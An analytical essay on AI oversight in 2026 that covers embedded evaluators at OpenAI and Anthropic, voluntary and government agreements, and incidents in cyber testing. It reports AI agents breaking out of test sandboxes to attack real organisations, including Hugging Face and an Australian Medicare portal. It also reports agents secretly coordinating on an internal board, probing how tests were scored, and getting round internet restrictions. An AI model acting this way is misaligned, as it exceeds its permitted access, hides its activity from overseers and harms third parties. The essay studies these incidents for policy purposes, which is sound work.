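Six days later, evaluators and researchers set out what they thought such promises should mean. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group for organisations that test AI. Its five conditions are roughly these:

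- The company should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on what it finds.
- Several organisations with different expertise should take part, and they should be free to report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
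- The company should not retaliate, for example by suing, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unwelcome report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The letter comes from people with an interest in generous terms for evaluators, but each condition addresses a fairly obvious way an assessment can go wrong.

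On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The terms below come from OpenAI's descriptions and from two critics' accounts, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Some details of the tasks come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

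| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and records for a team of six over four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without a published definition |
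| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably test its monitoring again | Records and saved versions of the model from that run, within agreed limits |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Apollo's assessors have much less access than an employee who studies the same risks, who can presumably talk to any colleague and read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve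 OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

METR had published a proposal in October under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment would be "less expansive" than this.

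The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Employees' statements are harder to use. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system missed a week of AI agents' work, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the gap in the records itself. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, without revealing what the engineer said.

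This improves on OpenAI's terms in the summer. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

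OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It also has a legitimate worry that an assessor who leaves may carry trade secrets to a rival, and its agreements include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods that seem meant to address this. But OpenAI had agreed to let assessors see source code and training data where they needed it, and it's hard to see why talking to an engineer outside the approved list would be much more dangerous.

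Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak knows the subject well, though he has a grievance. Mowshowitz is kinder about the programme because OpenAI accepted the assessors voluntarily and all four are credible, but he agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI described the assessments as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The assessments can fulfil the accord without meeting that promise, because the accord requires only an independent assessment and leaves the amount of access to the company.

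### Anthropic's evaluator, and the trade-off with independence

Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, as Amodei promised. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and the two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Accenture looks like a poor choice under the forum's first condition, that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company.

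The two companies have roughly opposite weaknesses. Anthropic offered more access, but to a firm that earns money from Anthropic's success. OpenAI chose mostly specialist research groups and gave them less access. Goodfire is a partial exception, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

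An evaluator with full access and a commercial tie to the developer may find a problem but describe it too gently, while an independent evaluator with narrow access may never find it. It isn't obvious which weakness is worse, but narrow access is probably easier for outsiders to correct for, because the evaluator can list what it didn't see. Readers have no similar way to adjust for gentle wording.

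Even METR has ties to the companies, which it discloses. It uses their products for free and depends on them for access to unreleased models, which it says encourages "a cordial relationship". It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff. It says it takes no other payment from them.

METR has also reviewed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only with the company's approval. The review shows that rival companies will give the same outside reviewer information they won't share with each other. METR's role was close to that of the shared auditor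 in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, but the companies had made no agreement to pause.

Evaluators have a weak bargaining position. Transluce's chief executive signed the September letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fall well short of the fifth condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses loses its access, and the company can ask a less demanding one. The main evaluators might have got better terms if they had all agreed to refuse anything below the forum's conditions. But that would also have been a minimum-effort game, because one group willing to accept less would undo the others' refusal.

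Nobody knows yet whether embedded evaluators make models safer. The nuclear industry's institute was five years old when its inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom, and the first careful study of Responsible Care used seven years of post-launch data. OpenAI's pledge can already be compared with the agreements that followed 65 days later, which provided considerably less access. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027, and its reports will show how much OpenAI removed and how often OpenAI declined to confirm what employees had said.

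### Agreements with governments, and the law

The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, includes governments as well as companies. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong, disclose what their models can do and develop common technical standards.

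On paper, the promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the White House accord, but BetaKit found no clear account of how anyone would enforce the call. Unless the signatories agree on what counts as going wrong, each company will presumably decide for itself. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Most of the signatory governments could do little to a large American developer except restrict it in their own markets.

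A still milder text followed on 4 December, when King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation. One principle is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court would need to know how to divide that responsibility, but the principle is hard to disagree with as a statement of intent, which is probably why so many rivals could support it.

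Separately, Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Talks like these give neither government authority over the other's developers. They could still be useful if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials would at least know whom to call.

A legal duty to accept evaluators would change the bargaining described above, because a company could no longer avoid a demanding evaluator by having none. NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations. The European Union's AI Act recommends them for large developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a company can comply while giving them a very small role, as long as it describes that role accurately. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted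 laws under which "independent verification organizations" would check developers' work. A state that approved or registered such organisations could apply one test of independence to all of them, while under the accord each company in effect applies its own. According to Duball, most state lawmakers have focused on other issues, mainly chatbots and automated decisions about people.

### Who should write the standards, build the tools and run the tests

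Nguyen and colleagues recommend splitting a future oversight body into three separately funded parts. One would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. Another would build shared testing tools, which the companies would pay for and help build. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The commentary suggests combining a research institute used to handling secrets, such as RAND, with a civil-rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

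Their main reason is conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings turned out far too generous. FINRA tries to manage the same problem by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members' interests can change.

The two American plans fall well short of this advice. Under the accord, each company writes its own standards, builds its own controls and hires its own auditor. The planned standards authority would write standards, certify auditors and possibly run tests, and Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for such a body. A standards body funded this way has some reason to choose standards that its funders can already meet, and nobody inside it has much reason to object.

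The best argument against separating standard-setting from inspection is the nuclear industry, whose own institute did both, though it had a federal regulator behind it. Separation may also lead people who write specifications far from the laboratories to ask for tests that nobody knows how to run, and three organisations can each assume that another is handling a new danger, much as the commands around Ghormach did. The commentary doesn't name anyone who would pay for the specifications, and with Congress deadlocked, "neutral, non-industry money" may be hard to find.

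The middle part needs more caution than Nguyen and colleagues give it. Shared tools make results comparable, but whoever builds a tool can bias the results without meaning to. Anthropic may have done this in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's models in an environment built for Claude. If companies build the tools, the evaluators should at least be able to inspect and change them.

Two of their other proposals look easier to adopt. Under the first, companies would commit both money and access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad report. OpenAI and Anthropic could write this into their existing agreements without waiting for a new institution. Under the second, the planners would decide who may see which information before any test finds something that governments want to keep secret. A body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies,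 and officials who had to improvise would probably classify too much.

Nguyen and colleagues would also certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than any single model, because models change between tests and the science of testing them is immature. That is sensible, but as with Responsible Care's later certification, good procedures don't guarantee good results. Six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors will have to decide how to divide their time between reading procedures and trying to make the models misbehave.

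## Incidents and disputes in which developers' separate rules mattered

From April 2026, AI models from four competing companies broke into real organisations' systems while Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was testing how well they could hack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google announced their cases separately, so at first they seemed to the public to be separate breakouts. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular confirmed in September that all four cases were part of the same issue.

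In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers on a closed network and find hidden information. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation, and the model attacked the real one. OpenAI and Google each described a similar coincidence. The companies have not named the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether models from different companies attacked the same one.

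Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. In Anthropic's account, responsibility was shared more widely. Either party could have checked the connections before testing or watched the logs during it, and apparently neither did so well enough. As in Ghormach, two organisations were otherwise cooperating, but neither made sure that a necessary job was done.

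### How the warning travelled

| Company | When it learned of its case | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | Its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July | Irregular told it | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, by Irregular's account | Irregular told it | 18 September |

The first useful warning came on 21 July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed a separate incident in which its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, found three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July.

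Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July and also mentioned related incidents at other developers. Meta said it learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said it told all the affected companies in late July. If so, everyone involved knew within about a week of Anthropic's discovery, although the public announcements were seven weeks apart.

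The warning therefore passed between rivals through a contractor they shared. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions warning the other directly, but a confidential warning might have left no public trace. The dates of the announcements don't show whether there was one, because a company may warn others privately long before or after it says anything in public.

A shared tester can spread both mistakes and warnings. The shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme was attractive partly because it would apply the same tests to every developer. In this incident, one outside tester accidentally connected several companies' models to the internet. But once one client had found the problem, the tester could warn all of them within days, which would have been harder if each had used a different firm.

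Irregular disclosed less in public. On 7 August a spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told Google about the problem by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and a tester that names its clients without permission would soon lose them. But for another six weeks, the public knew of only three affected companies.

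### When a company thinks it should tell the public

Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity firm's testing, and Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that the model had stopped each time without doing further damage, and that it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google had notified the authorities and that its head of security engineering said it had made sure the three companies knew.

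This has some merit, because the victims and the other developers using the faulty test environment most needed to know, and they apparently did. But developers that use other testers could also have learned from the case, and they received no private notice.

Anthropic followed a different rule and published all three of its incidents, including one that also ended when the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Meta's announcement came amid a report in The Information, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on unnamed people. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with reporting the case first. The public record of this one fault therefore depended on what each company thought deserved an announcement, and partly on which reporters had good sources.

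### What the Frontier Model Forum had prepared

All four companies already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body with a confidential channel for safety information. In March 2025, members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about certain serious risks. The forum first tried the arrangement among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of knowledge that may prevent future harm. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a defined event. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. Irregular's calls to its clients in July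 were mainly incident response, since the clients had to stop tests and find out whom their models had harmed. Google's notice to the authorities was closer to incident reporting, and Anthropic's published lessons were information sharing.

The forum's agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as ways round its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
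- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously

A contractor's misconfigured network doesn't fit neatly into any of these. A member that wanted to warn the others could probably describe the incident as evidence of a dangerous capability, and the agreement lets recipients use what they learn to improve evaluations and plan for incidents. But a member could also justify saying nothing by arguing that the fault lay in somebody else's equipment. The forum kept the scope narrow so that members would receive information they could act on. That is reasonable, but test environments now look like an obvious addition.

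The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe any. It also recommends that mandatory reporting cover only precisely defined incidents, and that near misses and less serious events go through voluntary channels. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports to notice the important ones, and that companies would share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange could trigger a legal duty to report.

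The forum's members are companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a short list. Their argument still has some merit, because an agency with ten staff can't investigate thousands of minor errors. But in the Irregular cases, a threshold of serious harm might have required Anthropic to report that its model had reached a database of real records, while Google might have treated its own incident as a near miss. An authority would then have learned of one company's accident and missed the common cause. A threshold based on unauthorised access to an outside system would have caught both incidents, as would a duty on testers to report faults that affect more than one client.

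A joint body could also have set a common standard for test environments before any of this happened. Instead, companies are rewriting the rules separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation, state the limits of the exercise as instructions, and monitor it in real time. OpenAI promised its own review of third-party testing and planned to bring testers, government institutes and other developers together. Irregular is writing a white paper. A tester with four large clients could end up with four sets of rules, although it could build one environment that meets the strictest rule on each point.

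Lahav and Britain's AI Security Institute have both argued that some models may need controlled internet access for a realistic test. Such access carries risks, as the institute found in an evaluation that began on 25 July. It deliberately gave agents internet access but did not explain clearly what they could use it for. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the others a model from another developer. In one, the OpenAI model used access details that the other company's agent had left exposed online. Neither developer's safety policy could easily have dealt with that interaction, and only the institute could see what both agents had done.

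### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident at Hugging Face was more serious because the models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse for an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The models had only a narrow route to software packages, but they exploited previously unknown weaknesses to get from there to Hugging Face's systems.

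The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely cause, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI then worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation, briefed its board's safety committee and reported the previously unknown flaw to the software's makers.

In early August, OpenAI's researchers said that the models had been using an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

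METR must therefore have seen a large part of the agents' communications, and it was free to publish figures embarrassing to OpenAI. It also reached a somewhat different conclusion about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that they did it to get the test's solutions, but to METR they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were after the scoring system.

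The investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for records of what happened inside its systems. Hugging Face's logs could show when the agents arrived and what they touched, but not what they had discussed beforehand. A standing joint investigator with agreed access to both the developer's and the victim's records could have started in July without negotiating first. It would probably have been faster than METR, but it might have been no more accurate.

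Anthropic planned a similar outside review. When it disclosed its July incidents, it was talking to METR about giving METR all the relevant transcripts and some access to the models. Although still only a plan, this would be broader than the access to selected records that OpenAI later gave its embedded assessors.

### How little the count of incidents proves

The four companies' cases are weaker evidence that developers are losing control of their models if one misconfiguration caused them all, because they are then closer to one observation than to four. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote, before the Meta and Google cases were public, that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. The British institute's test and the attack on Hugging Face had other causes, so they add further evidence.

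The number of known incidents also depends on who has looked, so a developer that reports none may have better controls or may not have searched. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Most of those test environments were probably configured correctly, so this rate isn't the chance that a model will attack somebody when it can. When the company later searched far more widely, it found a fourth incident, also in an environment built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

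Companies also revise what they think their own incidents mean. On 30 July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it wrote that they also reflected two alignment problems. Its models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less comfortable view, but anyone who read only the July account would have missed these alignment problems.

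Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. Google says its model also stopped. This might mean newer models behave better, but the models faced different tasks and evidence, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

### Notifying a government

OpenAI learned in August that an agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The delay was somewhere between ten days and almost six weeks. Anthropic began notifying victims three days after it found its own incidents, and those three days included a weekend. The British institute took six days to tell OpenAI about the events it detected on 28 July.

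The delay may have occurred because OpenAI needed time to work out what the agent had done, or whether it had done anything that mattered. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines are often too short for a proper analysis and can produce unreliable reports. But an affected organisation can protect itself before the full analysis is ready, by changing passwords or preserving its logs as soon as it knows of an intrusion.

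A joint rule could separate the first notice from the full explanation. A developer might have to tell the affected organisation within, say, three days of having good reason to suspect unauthorised access, and explain what happened a month later. If the notice turned out to be a false alarm, a government would have wasted some time, which seems a minor harm when the system belongs to a national health scheme. The Australian case also doesn't fit the forum's categories well, because the government was both the affected party and a possible regulator. A company's engineers might want to warn the government immediately while the company's lawyers worried about making a formal report.

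### Separate pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, but neither appears to have made its pause depend on the other's. The table below draws on Anthropic's account and, for OpenAI, on *Path to Astra* and two press reports, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks.

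| | Anthropic, from July | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that models had reached the internet during tests | Followed the Hugging Face attack | An agent in training got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
| Scope | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; the largest planned run also stayed on hold | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
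| Duration | Brief for internal evaluations, several weeks for the training | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | No end date announced |
| Restart | New monitoring and isolation; outside testers had to accept new practices | The company's own decision | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

Press reports differ on what triggered the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, linked it to the incident of 20 September.

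Anthropic's restart conditions were more specific than OpenAI's. Before resuming internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic built a program to detect and block attempts to leave the test environment, and moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review or better monitoring. An outsider could at least ask whether each of these steps had been taken, whereas OpenAI's September condition, confidence in its own safeguards, is much harder for anyone else to check.

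Anthropic's pauses also went beyond its written policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a competitor who read the policy in June would have underestimated what Anthropic would do in July. This extra caution is encouraging, but voluntary pauses also make coordination harder because other developers cannot predict when the next one will come or how long it will last.

These pauses do not show that companies will pause together when it really matters. They covered only part of each company's work, and most of the ones with a known end lasted weeks. The companies also had their own reasons to stop, because they were repairing faults that could have embarrassed them again at any moment. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, many students likewise made only the cheap contributions. A test of the harder case would need a long pause that made a company lose customers while a rival carried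 on.

Anthropic distinguishes between a company putting safety before speed in its own decisions and an arrangement that stops the whole field from racing, and it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for the second. If one had existed in August, both companies could have been asked to file what they had stopped and what would let them restart, without having to use the same conditions.

### Limits on military use

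A developer's rules can also conflict with a customer's. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

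The department argues that elected governments, legislatures and courts decide what the armed forces may do. It said that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, but that a private company should not be able to veto military decisions. Its position also reflects a practical worry that, if a supplier's limits are vague, an officer may have to ask the company during an operation whether a task is allowed, much as French trainers in Afghanistan had to call Paris.

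Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for weapons that act without human control, and that the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A supplier also normally has the right to decide what it sells and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

Each argument seems right about a different question. A government can reasonably choose another supplier if a product's limits get in its way. Punishing a company for its terms is a much larger step, especially if the punishment also affects the company's business with other defence contractors. A court can decide whether the department was entitled to take that step without deciding whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

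Anthropic's caveats were fairly good ones, because there were only two and Anthropic declared them in advance. But Anthropic had less leverage than Germany had in NATO. NATO needed Germany's troops and could hardly punish Germany, while the department could turn to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February and said that the agreement contained similar limits. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused, but no rule obliged OpenAI to consult Anthropic first. Developers would have a stronger position if they agreed on the terms they would all refuse, but they might also face the antitrust objection that they were organising a boycott.
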